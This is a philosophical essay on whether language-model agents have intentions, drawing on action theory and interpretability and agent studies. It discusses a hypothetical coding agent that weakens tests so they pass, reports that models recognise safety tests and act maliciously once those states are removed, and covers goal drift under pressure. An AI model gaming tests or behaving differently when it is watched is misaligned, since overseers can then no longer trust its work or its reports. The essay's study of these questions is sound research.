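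Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, say that a model's internal representations come from training. To represent something in the world, a state must carry information about it, and training must have preserved the state because that information helped. The link to the world can be indirect. A model can learn about dogs from text by people who have met dogs, just as people learn about quarks and ancient cities from books and diagrams. When engineers train a chatbot further to give accurate answers, training preserves the states that help it get the facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that giving a model a camera or a robot body would not be enough, because its states would still need the right learning history.

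A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, argues that the functions come instead from what people design, deploy or use a system to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained only to predict text. A component gets its function by contributing to the function of the whole, even if the engineers don't know how it does so. Ancient Roman concrete, for example, lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but the abstract maintains that forming the plates was still the minerals' function, because it helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

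The two views can disagree about the payroll agent. Suppose its training rewarded it for passing tests, even when it weakened them to pass, while the company uses it to make sure staff receive the right pay. A state that leads the agent to weaken a test is then doing what training selected it for, but not what the company uses the agent for. The abstract's view would help an engineer who wants to know what is going wrong in the current product.

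This account is less suitable for deciding what an agent intends. The abstract is mainly about states that carry information. If we extended its account to goals, an aim that served no purpose of the designers or users, such as tidying the library for its own sake, would have no function and so no content. Yet a user who asks "did it mean to do that?" may be worried about exactly this kind of aim. The contents of the agent's states would also change if another company used the same weights for a different purpose, even though the network itself had not changed. And Searle could say that content that depends on people's purposes is derived by definition. Basing content on training history avoids some of these problems, because training may select states that raise the engineers' chosen score in ways the engineers never wanted.

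### Representations without settled dispositions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein use all these theories to argue that language models do represent the world. They think the evidence suggests that a model's internal states carry information, cause its outputs, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. One of their main examples is a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they edited that activity, its next move usually changed to suit the edited position.

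Goldstein and Levinstein also report contrary evidence. Some researchers think the Othello model chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that even a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of their conditions to a degree, though language models satisfy them more fully.

Most of this evidence concerns states that describe how things are. To have beliefs, desires and intentions, a system also needs stable dispositions to act. Their conclusion about these dispositions is much more cautious, and they say the question remains "genuinely open". They find striking new evidence in coding agents, which break a task into subgoals, change course when a plan fails and often write out a plan and follow it. But they see three complications: an agent's goals come from the user's prompt, it starts each session without memories, and its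 training may have left it with a patchwork of competing tendencies instead of an ordered set of goals.

The first complication matters less for intention than it might for desire, since the accountant with the tax return also got her goal from someone else. A lack of memory between sessions limits how long an intention could last, but the payroll job might take only an hour. The patchwork is the main difficulty, especially since a small change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires.

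They suggest two answers. Each session might involve a separate agent with its own goals, so that the agent playing chess today has no interest in the poetry another agent wrote yesterday. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the behaviour, in which case a model that contradicts itself may be lying rather than lacking beliefs. The first answer is plausible when the tasks differ, but it doesn't help if the payroll agent would repair the library when asked to "get the tests passing" and weaken the tests when asked to "make the tests pass".

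### Goals that undo one another

Finding a real goal inside a system doesn't show that the system works steadily towards anything. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* (2026) that realists about agency need to also require an agent's goals to be reasonably coherent. In his example, someone at a buffet wants both to eat and to keep her friends' respect. She needs a fairly stable way of weighing these goals, because she would keep undermining herself if she put food first at one moment and her reputation first the next.

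Interpretivists don't have to add coherence as a separate requirement, because they ascribe goals from a pattern in behaviour, and without some coherence there would be no pattern. Realists can identify representations one at a time, so they might find several genuine goals in a system that achieves none of them. Suppose one state in the payroll agent directs it to give functions clearer names and another directs it to keep its changes to a minimum. Each could satisfy Ward's definition, and the agent could still keep renaming functions and changing them back, achieving neither goal.

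Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree, since people are often incoherent too. He also thinks a system needs more coherence as its ways of choosing what to do become more complicated, because it then has more ways of undoing its own work. His requirement differs from Bratman's demand that plans be consistent. The buffet guest could carry out both her plans, so they are consistent, but she would still lack coherence in Shea's sense if the relative importance of food and friends kept changing. Shea is writing about agency in general, but his point is also relevant to intention, because an intention is supposed to settle a choice, and a state does little to settle one if a rival state soon overturns it.

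### Looking inside is not enough

Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier for realists to answer than for interpretivists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that this access will be enough. They borrow a neuroscience paper's comparison to someone who studies an ostrich feather in isolation and so never learns that flight exists.

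Their objection is clearest in the case of belief. Bratman distinguished believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as true for some practical purpose. The payroll agent might accept that the library is correct while working on something else, without believing that it is. Acceptance can depend on the stakes, while belief should depend on the evidence and stay the same across contexts. A probe that detects whether a model is treating a sentence as true doesn't distinguish the two, so researchers would have to change the stakes and see what the model does.

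A similar problem arises about commitment. In an experiment on rhyming, a rhyme word that the model had not chosen still influenced how it wrote the line. Williams, in another paper, took this as evidence against a commitment like the ones people make. Friedman and Duede reply that sensible people keep a backup plan. Someone who intends to take the early train may book a hotel near the coach station in case of a strike, and this does not show that she is undecided. To find out whether an unchosen option is a fallback or a sign of indecision, we need to know what the system does when its first choice is available and when it isn't.

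Friedman and Duede also suggest that researchers can answer many practical questions by studying behaviour and largely ignoring whether models have mental states. A realist can accept their argument without accepting this suggestion. Ward's own definition requires behavioural evidence, because we can tell whether a state could bring about an outcome in several ways only by finding out what it leads to in different circumstances.

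### What would settle the payroll case

An interpretivist would want to see many runs of the payroll agent under varied conditions. Researchers could lock the date library, reword the request or take away a tool. If the agent behaved across these runs as we would expect of something that intended to get the tests to pass, and no simpler account predicted its behaviour as well, the interpretivist would have all the proof there could be. If a trivial rewording made the agent behave very differently, the case for an intention would be much weaker.

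A realist would treat the same results as a reason to look for the internal state that produced them. Researchers might find a state that appears to represent passing tests, and alter it so that, if they had understood it correctly, it would represent a faster payroll program instead. If the agent then worked towards speed by whatever means were available, they would have good evidence that the state was a directive representation.

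To show that the state they had found was an intention, researchers would also have to check it for the marks of one. Friedman and Duede report five, which Williams drew from Bratman and others: an intention has the right direction of fit, commits the agent, plays a central part in planning, can concern the distant future, and can have content abstract enough to satisfy in many ways. A realist who agreed with Shea would also check that the agent weighed this goal against its others in a stable way. Searle would not accept any of this as proof, because he thinks a program could do it all without any intrinsic intentionality.

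Interpretivists and realists could still disagree if the agent passed every behavioural test but researchers found only thousands of narrow rules inside it, as some think they have found in the Othello model. An interpretivist would say that the agent intends to get the tests to pass. A realist could deny this, or could say that the rules together make up the state, but would then have to explain how they differ from the rows of a table. One way to find out whether they differ would be to change the goal. If a single alteration redirected thousands of rules at once towards making the program faster, the rules would be working together as one state, whereas someone would have to rewrite the table's rows one by one.

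## What has been found inside language models

Researchers can already redirect a language model by altering its internal states, although the states they have altered so far are much simpler than a goal such as "all payroll tests pass". These states are lists of numbers, one list for each token, which the model revises from layer to layer. Researchers can record these numbers or add to them while the model is running. A recording shows only that certain numbers correlate with a certain output. If researchers change the numbers and the output changes as predicted, the numbers were helping to produce it.

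### A state that sets a task

A model that receives the words "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up" will usually continue with "down", although nobody has told it to give opposites. Eric Todd and colleagues looked for the internal states that make this possible. The philosopher Iwan Williams describes their findings in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*. Examples of opposites reliably produced a particular state, which the researchers called a function vector. When they copied it into the model while it was processing the word "common" with no examples, the model answered "rare". They found other function vectors for translating English into Spanish and for naming a country's capital.

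Someone taking a puzzle test can see that a list consists of opposites and still refuse to continue it. Continuing it takes something more like an intention, in addition to a belief about the list. A function vector seems to resemble the intention more than the belief, since adding it to the model's activations is enough to make the model give an opposite.

On Zina Ward's account, a directive representation must be able to bring about its outcome through different behaviours. The vector for opposites leads to "down" after "up" and to "rare" after "common", but these different outputs don't establish that kind of flexibility, because a calculator's square-root key also gives a different result for each number while performing the same operation every time. A better test would be to forbid the word "rare", insert the vector and see whether the model wrote "scarce" instead. If it did, the vector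 would look less like a key that starts one operation and more like a state aimed at finding an opposite.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave the company's language model, Claude, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have chosen the rhyme only when it reached the last word, or chosen it first and written towards it. To find out which, the researchers broke the model's activity down into simpler components called features. A feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before Claude had produced any of the second. Williams explains on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast that this feature made "rabbit" more likely as the last word and also influenced the words leading up to it.

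In July 2026 Anthropic published a similar experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It used a new tool, the Jacobian lens, which estimates what words a model is ready to say. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], where t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ for the token in position t, and h_final,t′ is the list in the final layer at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first list alters the second. E is the average over many positions in a thousand texts. Averaging picks out states that tend to make the model output a word in many kinds of text, not only the current one. The researchers apply J_ℓ to the model's current numbers, convert the result into scores for words and read off the highest-scoring words. Many of these words never appear in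 the model's output.

Given "The soldier marched into the night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. The researchers then swapped the component for "fight" with the one for "light" and left the rest of the activity unchanged. The model now ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

The change to "morning" is better evidence of planning than the change to "light". A state that only stored the last word could have produced "the coming light". This state also changed the preceding word to fit the new ending, much as intending to go somewhere else would change a person's route. But "morning light" is a very common phrase, so the plan needed to reach only two words ahead in this part of the experiment.

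Another experiment in the paper comes closer to a decision. The model read a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and a statement that the outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch, then answer with one letter. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but before the answer the lens showed mainly words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. When the researchers swapped the "repeat" and "switch" states, the model's choice flipped in both versions. Each state represented one of two options and made the model take it, which is part of what an intention does. But it did so only for a moment, so the experiment can't show whether the state would have lasted through a distraction.

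Exchanges like these often fail. The researchers tried them on 50 factual questions with an unspoken middle step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across all the questions, the expected answer came out on top in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In its basic form, the lens also covers only concepts that the model can express in a single token. This includes "fight" but excludes "all payroll tests pass", so failing to find that goal in a coding agent would be little evidence that the agent lacked it.

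### Five marks and a mixed result

Williams's "Intention-like representations in language models?" compares function vectors and the rhyme features with human intentions, using the five marks he drew from Bratman and others. He does not claim that these marks are an agreed definition. The abstract, on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, describes the result as mixed.

| Mark | Example in people | Function vectors and rhyme features |
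|---|---|---|
| Directive function: the state makes the world match it | Intending to put beer in the fridge | Some evidence, with complications |
| Distality: it can concern the near or distant future | Clicking one's fingers now, or retiring in one's sixties | Fairly strong, but over an uncertain range |
| Abstraction: it can leave details open | Wanting no particular job, as long as it pays well | Fairly strong, but over an uncertain range |
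| Commitment: it settles a choice and resists reopening | Choosing the cake over the diet | Weakest |
| Planning: it calls for means and rules out conflicting plans | Buying tickets for next summer's holiday | Fairly strong, mainly from the rhymes |

The evidence for planning includes connections that resemble reasoning from ends to means. A feature for finding a rhyme with "it" activated the features for "rabbit" and "habit", either of which would provide the rhyme.

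Whether a state has a directive function may depend on timing. A model processes the whole prompt before it produces anything, so a function vector that becomes active halfway through the prompt isn't yet directing any output, and may only describe the kind of list in the prompt. The same state could then take on a directive role once the model starts to write.

The other complication is that, on function-based theories, a state's function depends on why evolution or training preserved it. A model doesn't write anything during pretraining, so pretraining can't have preserved a state *because* it directed the model's writing well. The state's directive effect could be a by-product of its use in prediction. Later training often scores text that the model has produced, so it could give the state a directive function. Williams therefore thinks some models may have states with this function, while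 others have states that merely play the causal role.

Williams mainly doubts whether the model commits to an ending. When the "rabbit" feature was active, so were features for other endings, including "habit" and "grab it", and they all seemed to influence the line. An intention should have settled which ending to use, but the model's features seem only to bias the choice. Williams suspects that this may result from how these networks work, because so many features are always active at once and a bias is usually enough for the task.

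The model's output also varies between runs, because a program draws each token at random according to the probabilities. This randomness can't be the whole problem. If engineers had the program always take the most probable token, the couplet would end the same way every time, but the rival rhymes would still affect how the model wrote it. The variation also doesn't prove that the model is undecided, since a woman whose hand sometimes slips on the ticket machine may still be sure where she is going.

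Friedman and Duede reply that sensible people keep a backup plan. This explains why "habit" might remain available, but a backup plan should not usually affect how someone carries out their main plan. A more useful experiment would track the competing features as the model writes the line. If "habit" faded as the model wrote "His hunger was like a", the model might be settling on an ending gradually. Researchers could also briefly suppress "rabbit" partway through. If the feature came back on its own and the model still steered towards it, that would be some evidence of the stability Bratman requires. If "habit" took over at once, there would be little reason to say the model was committed to "rabbit".

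*Intention Collapse* (2026) defines "intention" broadly, as the model's whole internal state just before it produces any text, while denying that models literally think like humans. By this definition a model always has an intention before it starts writing, however undecided it is, so we can't use it to tell whether the model has settled on "rabbit".

Williams doesn't think the original question must have a yes or no answer. If intentions have a cluster of features, a state can have some and lack others, and calling it intention-like in certain respects may be more informative than forcing it into one category. This helps explain how he could go further on the narrower question of art. "Artificial Artists and their Intentions", which he wrote with five co-authors, distinguishes three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art, and argues that all three may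 arise in some generative models. A painter can begin with several possible pictures in mind and choose between them while painting, so weak commitment might matter less for art than for keeping a promise.

### An agent on a grid

In 2026, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examined a language-model agent that had to find its way across a two-dimensional grid to a goal. The researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones while varying grid size, obstacle density and the arrangement of goals. The agent's performance depended on the task's difficulty, but it coped with changes that left the difficulty the same and with grids that had more than one goal. An agent that had only memorised some routes would probably have done worse when the layout changed.

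The study combines these measurements with an analysis of the model's internal representations, which can help explain a wrong turn. If the agent walks away from the goal, it may have stopped pursuing it or may be mistaken about the goal's location, and an observer can't tell which from the moves alone. If the model's internal map puts the goal in the wrong corner and the agent heads for that corner, the agent is wrong about the location, and we can still explain its moves by the goal.

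Only a comparison of this kind can separate something like a belief from something like an aim, because each can hide a fault in the other. But the researchers gave the agent its destination, and a grid offers few competing goals. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the agent is directed at the goal than that it is committed to it.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether Claude models could distinguish a word they had been about to produce from one that somebody else had inserted (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*). The researchers showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in a random answer for it, such as "bread". When they then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically said that it had been an accident.

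The researchers repeated the test after adding the concept of bread to the model's earlier activity. To do this, they recorded its activity when it was about to answer "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the result at a point before the inserted answer. The model then became more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. In one case it began to defend the word, then backed down because its explanation was bizarre.

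The researchers used 50 pairs, each made up of a sentence and an inserted word. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models they tested, showed the largest effect, though many others showed it to some degree. Planting the concept later, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant the word, had no similar effect. The researchers also compared the results with those from planting an unrelated concept, and checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence.

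The model was easily fooled about its own intentions, but its error is the best evidence that its answer drew on something internal. If it had only reread the conversation and judged that "bread" was an unlikely reply, changing its earlier activity should have made no difference. The change did matter, so the answer depended partly on the model's internal activity before the word appeared.

It is harder to tell whether the earlier state was an intention or a forecast. The researchers put "intentions" in quotation marks and explain them as the model's predictions of its next word. They suggest that part of the network may simply check whether the word matches the earlier prediction. A man who feels a sneeze coming can tell his own sneeze from a recording without having intended to sneeze. His forecast is separate from the cause of the sneeze, but a model's forecast is much closer to the cause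 of its next word, because the program picks that word from the model's predictions.

A model also predicts words in text that it isn't writing, so that closeness does not make the prediction an intention. Researchers could run the same test on the user's words by inserting an odd word into the user's message, planting the matching concept beforehand and asking the model whether the user had meant the word. If the results looked the same, the model would probably be checking whether words are expected, whoever produces them. If planting the concept changed only the model's answers about its own words, the check would be more like knowledge of what it was doing. The Anthropic researchers leave open how far models tie internal states to the assistant rather than to the user or anyone else in a transcript.

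Their other results show that this access was unreliable. They told Opus 4.1 that they might plant a thought and asked it to report any it detected. Under the best conditions they found, it detected and named the planted thought in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without a planted thought, it never claimed to detect one. Each experiment used only one or a few forms of prompt, and planting a thought creates a situation that never occurred in the models' training.

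*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* returned to this task with Sonnet 4.5. When a claim to have detected a planted thought was inserted, the model was most likely to name "elephant" as the thought. The lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the instructions. When "lightning" was planted at that earlier stage, the model reported lightning. So even when a claim about a planted thought is false, the word it names can have a real source inside the model.

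The same paper found that a state can guide what a model writes without being available for the model to report. When the model continued a passage with lines of a certain length, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers instead asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and the same change turned the answer from 46 to 65. This pattern held across eleven passages. Anscombe could accept some of this, because a woman on a ladder can know that she is reaching for a book without knowing how she keeps her balance. But when a user asks a coding agent about its work, the answer may come from different states than the ones that guided the work.

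In other cases the two are connected. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations even when nobody interrupted. The lens now showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" in those situations, and removing the new states undid most of the improvement. Training the model to give something much like an answer to Anscombe's question "Why?" had therefore also changed what it did.

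Other experiments come close to training a model to have a preference and then asking it what the preference is. According to the review of earlier work in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between options using randomly generated weights, and it could report those weights without seeing the choices it had made. Binder and colleagues found that models could learn to predict their own behaviour better than other models could. Song and colleagues replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and found no extra advantage when a model predicted itself. A person might likewise be good at predicting her twin. Even perfect knowledge of a standing preference would not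 be practical knowledge, since a cautious man can know that he is cautious without knowing what he is doing.

### Representing somebody else's intention

The "rabbit" feature might represent where a poet who had written the first line would be heading, without the model itself intending to get there. People's writing often makes sense only given what they or their characters want, so a model will predict the rest of a ransom note better if one of its states represents what the kidnapper wants. That state will shape the next words much as the kidnapper's own intention would have. Similarly, a novelist can work out how her murderer plans to poison someone, and choose her words accordingly, without intending to poison anyone.

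Models represent other people's intentions. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports an internal state that represents what a user meant and is largely separate from a general tendency to offer feedback. At the strength used in one intervention, this state could override the user's explicit request. A state can evidently represent one person's intention and still control what the model does, so we can't tell whose intention a state represents just from finding that it controls the output.

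One reply is that the difference matters less once a model has tools. The murderer in the novel harms nobody because the novelist acts on her own intentions rather than his. But if a coding agent continues the words of an imagined saboteur and writes a tool call that deletes a folder, the harness deletes the folder. This gives engineers good reason not to take comfort from the objection, but it doesn't answer it, because a folder can be deleted without anyone intending it, as when a sleepwalker does it.

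Another reply is that imitation can involve intentions. An actor playing Macbeth doesn't intend to kill Duncan, but she does intend to pick up the dagger and say the lines. If a model resembles her, it may lack its character's intention and still have one of its own, such as the desire Frankish describes, to play the chat game. The objector can say that imitation needs no intention, since a stick insect resembles a twig without trying to. But then there is no performer whose real aims we could contrast with the state in the model, so we can't conclude that the state merely belongs to a performance. We still have to ask whether it plays the role of an intention.

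Williams's point about training suggests a more limited reply. The objection seems strongest for a model that has only been pretrained, because it has been trained only to predict other people's text. Later training changes this. In the experiments with planted thoughts, the pretrained models did no better than chance once the researchers accounted for false alarms, and only models with further training succeeded. The workspace experiments also compared a model before and after further training. Afterwards, reactions that fit the assistant, such as concern about safety, appeared in the lens while the model was still reading the user's message. The lens showed "fictional" when the model played a character other than Claude, and "BUT" when the researchers made it begin an answer that went against its preferences.

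One objection is that the assistant is just another character, which the model has learned to play more often than the rest. On this view, "fictional" marks a fiction within a fiction. That may be right, but the model still does not treat all its characters alike, and the marking can affect what it does. In some safety tests the lens showed "fake" or "fictional", apparently because the model had recognised the test. Removing those states sometimes led the model to behave maliciously when it otherwise had not.

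Researchers could look for the same separation in a coding agent by giving it access to a real date library and asking it to write a story about a programmer who sabotages one. If the lens showed the saboteur's plan but the agent left the real library alone, the model would be keeping the character's intention separate from whatever controlled its tools. The researchers could then remove the state for "fictional" and see whether the agent started changing the real library's files.

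## Carrying out a goal and adopting it

A coding agent that writes a story about a saboteur has to represent the saboteur's intention without acting on it. When a user asks the agent to get the payroll tests to pass, it again has to represent someone else's intention, but this time the user wants it to act. Employees are often in this position. An employee hears that her manager wants something done, and at some point she intends to do it too.

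### What happens to an instruction

Suppose a manager emails an accountant and asks her to prepare a client's tax return by Friday. She could understand the request and still decline, perhaps because the client is her brother. She could also say yes only to end the conversation, so accepting the job isn't the same as settling on doing it. Once she has settled on it, she starts to plan for it by asking the client for his receipts and turning down another job on Thursday. She keeps the goal until she finishes the return or has a reason to drop it, such as the client moving to another firm.

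Understanding the email isn't enough for her to adopt the goal, since she also understands requests that she refuses. Davidson would say that she adopts it when she judges without qualification in favour of preparing the return. Bratman would agree that she intends it from then on, but because she then plans around it, for example by working out how to get the receipts and ruling out Thursday's job. For Anscombe, she already has the intention if she is asking for the receipts *in order to* prepare the return. A representational realist would look for the point at which a state about the finished return starts to direct her behaviour, instead of only recording what her manager wants. An interpretivist doesn't need to find an exact moment, because the intention consists in the pattern of her behaviour over the week.

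A coding agent may start editing files within seconds, without visibly accepting the job first. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't adopted the goal, because people often comply just as quickly. Someone who passes the salt when asked does so intentionally, even if she never considered refusing.

### Four grades of following an instruction

A goal can govern what someone does to a greater or lesser extent. It helps to distinguish four grades.

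| Grade | A person | A coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running a fixed routine | A clerk stamps every form that reaches his desk | A script runs the same tests every night |
| Forming subgoals | A courier finds another route when a road is closed | The agent repairs the date library because the tests depend on it |
| Taking over another's goal | The accountant turns down Thursday's job to leave time for the return | The agent objects to a later request that would make the tests fail again |
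| Endorsing the goal on reflection | She asks herself whether she should be working for this client, and decides that she should | The agent assesses whether the goal is worth pursuing, and would stop if it were not |

Running a routine and forming subgoals are both ways of carrying out a goal. Adoption begins when the agent makes the goal its own. A car's navigation system can form subgoals, since it finds a new route when the driver misses a turning. But it drops the old destination without any conflict if the driver enters a different one, whereas a passenger who has to reach the hospital would object to the change.

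People can endorse a goal without adopting it, like a smoker who thinks he should quit but hasn't decided to. They can also adopt a goal they don't endorse. An accountant may think her client is a crook who deserves a fine, and still plan her week around his tax return.

None of these grades depends on where the goal came from. The accountant can fully intend to prepare the return even though her manager supplied the goal. Ferreira likewise doesn't classify agents by the origin of their goals. He calls an agent "delegated" if someone holds a mandate for it to act on their behalf and can revoke that mandate, and "autonomous" otherwise, even if its goals originally came from outside.

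### Acting on somebody else's intention

Theories of action usually assume that people can act directly only on their own intentions. If so, the accountant must form her own intention before she can act on her manager's request. Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, argued that when people act together, one of them can act directly on another's intention, much as she acts on her own. In Roth's view, the accountant may not have to remake a decision that somebody else has made, just as she doesn't have to remake on Wednesday the decision she made on Monday.

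Roth first argues that acting together commits each participant. Suppose you and a friend intend to go to Las Vegas by car, and your friend can't drive. You couldn't coherently say "we're going to Vegas by car" and also insist that you won't drive, so the joint intention must commit you personally. It also gives your companion standing to complain. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack speeds up, Sue can object as a participant in the walk, which a passer-by can't do.

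Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, applies Roth's idea to instructions. In his example, a colleague phones and asks him to find a document in their shared office. She tells him to check the filing cabinet, then the bookshelf, then her desk, where he finds it. He does the searching but leaves the deliberating to her. Story thinks an instruction communicates an intention *for* the other person, who typically adopts it without deliberating about it independently. Most philosophers who discuss instructions instead treat them as ways of giving people reasons.

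Suppose the man in the office notices the document on the floor while walking to the bookshelf. If he has adopted the goal of finding it, he will pick it up and tell his colleague, but if he is only carrying out her instructions one at a time, he will step over it and check the shelf. Users could test a coding agent in a similar way by telling it to look for an error in one file when the error is plainly visible in another file it has to open first.

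If Story is right, an agent can adopt a user's goal without first considering whether to pursue it. But Roth and Story begin with people, who can already have intentions, so they don't show that a computer program can take over someone's intention. Their examples are also compatible with the ordinary view, since the man in the office might form his own intention very quickly each time his colleague speaks. Bratman's account of acting together offers little help here because it deliberately sets aside relations of authority. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) includes two people walking together but excludes a school trip led by a teacher.

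### Orders that exclude other reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the classic account of instructions as reasons in his 1975 book *Practical Reason and Norms*. In one of his examples, an officer orders a soldier called Jeremy to seize a tradesman's van. A friend gives Jeremy good reasons not to. Jeremy admits that his friend may be right but says that this isn't for him to decide, because orders are orders.

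Jeremy thinks he shouldn't act on his own assessment of his friend's reasons at all, which is different from thinking that the order outweighs them. Raz called the order an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. It is also an ordinary reason to take the van. Which reasons an order excludes depends on its scope. The accountant's instructions may exclude her preference for a more interesting client, but not her discovery that the return is fraudulent.

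This explains how someone can sensibly take over a goal without judging its merits. But a person can accept that an order is binding and still not adopt its goal. A frightened soldier may accept that he must advance but never decide to do it. Similarly, a language model may correctly state which of two instructions has priority and then follow the other.

### Making a goal one's own

Some philosophers require more of an agent before they call a goal fully its own. In his 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", Harry Frankfurt compared people addicted to the same drug. One hates his addiction. He wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire, and when he gives in, he feels that it has moved him against his will. Another is glad to be moved by it. Frankfurt said that people identify with a desire by wanting it to be the one that moves them. He used the word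 "wanton" for someone who has no such preferences about his own desires.

Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the person's own standpoint. Bratman's later work on self-governance, collected in his 2007 book *Structures of Agency*, offers an answer based on planning. People have policies about which considerations to treat as reasons when they deliberate. For example, a man with a bad temper might have a policy of giving no weight to his wish for revenge. This policy represents his own standpoint because it helps to keep his thought and action coherent over time, as long as it doesn't conflict with his other policies of the same kind.

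Christine Korsgaard's theory connects adoption more closely with reflection. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argued that self-conscious agents can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. They answer by reference to a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as being a parent or a citizen. A student who takes a course only because the department requires it can still be acting autonomously, since she obeys the requirement as someone who values being a student. On Korsgaard's view too, an end that comes from outside can become one's own.

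If the accountant despises the job, Frankfurt might say that she doesn't identify with her desire to do it, but she still intends to finish the return. Frankfurt and Bratman were mainly explaining free will and self-government, which require more than intention does. An AI agent that never reflected on its goals might be something like what Frankfurt calls a wanton, but it could still have intentions.

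A model that says "I believe this work is worthwhile" may not endorse the work, since the sentence could come from the same training that taught the model to sound cooperative. Evidence of a self-governing policy would have to come from how the agent weighs considerations across many tasks. For example, a coding agent might never treat a deadline as a reason to weaken a test, whatever the project and however a user worded the request.

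### Testing whether an agent has taken over a goal

We can test for adoption without waiting for reflection. If the payroll agent has adopted the user's goal, it should try something else when its first repair fails. It should resist a request that conflicts with the goal, or at least point out the conflict. A stray message shouldn't make it lose track of the goal. But it should stop if the company scraps the payroll program, since the goal would no longer serve a purpose. A fixed routine could also continue through every distraction, so persistence is better evidence of adoption in an agent that can stop for a good reason.

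*Distractions and failed plans.* Small interruptions can make a weak agent fail. *AndroidReality* (2026) describes a case in which a model called GUI-Owl-7B had to turn a phone's screen brightness up to the maximum. It opened the right panel, dismissed a message notification, ended up back on the home screen and declared the task complete. When the researchers added a program that compared the screen with the original goal, it flagged the mistake, and a separate recovery agent reopened the panel and moved the slider. The combined system kept the goal, although the model alone had not. Needing this help needn't count against adoption, since people also rely on reminders.

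Larger agents now keep to a goal for much longer. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build browser games from written specifications. The median build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the agent, and the harness condensed the agent's context several times. A language model reviewed a sample of each agent's operations and judged that 96 to 100 per cent still served the task. On the largest games, one agent's adherence to its original plan fell from 100 to 91.4 per cent in the last quarter of the run, while every operation sampled still served the goal. Nearly all the work outside the plan also served the goal, and it typically belonged to features approved after the agent had written the plan.

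Bratman would expect an agent with an intention to revise its plan while keeping its end. But this measure can't distinguish adopting a goal from carrying it out competently, because both would produce operations that serve the task. Persistence also doesn't carry over to every setting. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), which tested agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, reports that the share of goals four models completed was 1.5 to 30.1 percentage points lower on the longest tasks than on the shortest. *Push Your Agent* (2026) found that even stronger agents had trouble persisting until they had completed a large, specified number of items.

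*Pressure from a competing goal.* Researchers call it goal drift when an agent gradually departs from the goal it received. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. They then sent messages favouring the other goal, such as emails from worried investors, but never told the agent to change its goal. They measured drift as

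GD = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

where φ_b is the share of its budget that the agent put into suitable companies without pressure, and φ_e is the share with pressure. An agent that went from 80 to 60 per cent would score 0.2.

When the instructions merely stated the goal of maximising profits, the four models had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 over 30 rounds of trading. With emissions as the goal, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling them that the stated goal was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift. These models were from 2024, and when Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the stronger instructions in *Inherited Goal Drift*, every newer model they tested stayed at or near zero.

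Steady behaviour in this test is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent can keep buying profitable shares by copying what it did in earlier rounds. Arike and his co-authors tested this explanation by replacing the agent's earlier responses with random strings. The agents drifted more when the transcript contained more of these strings. Filling the same space with one repeated token had much less effect, so the transcript's length was not the main cause. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

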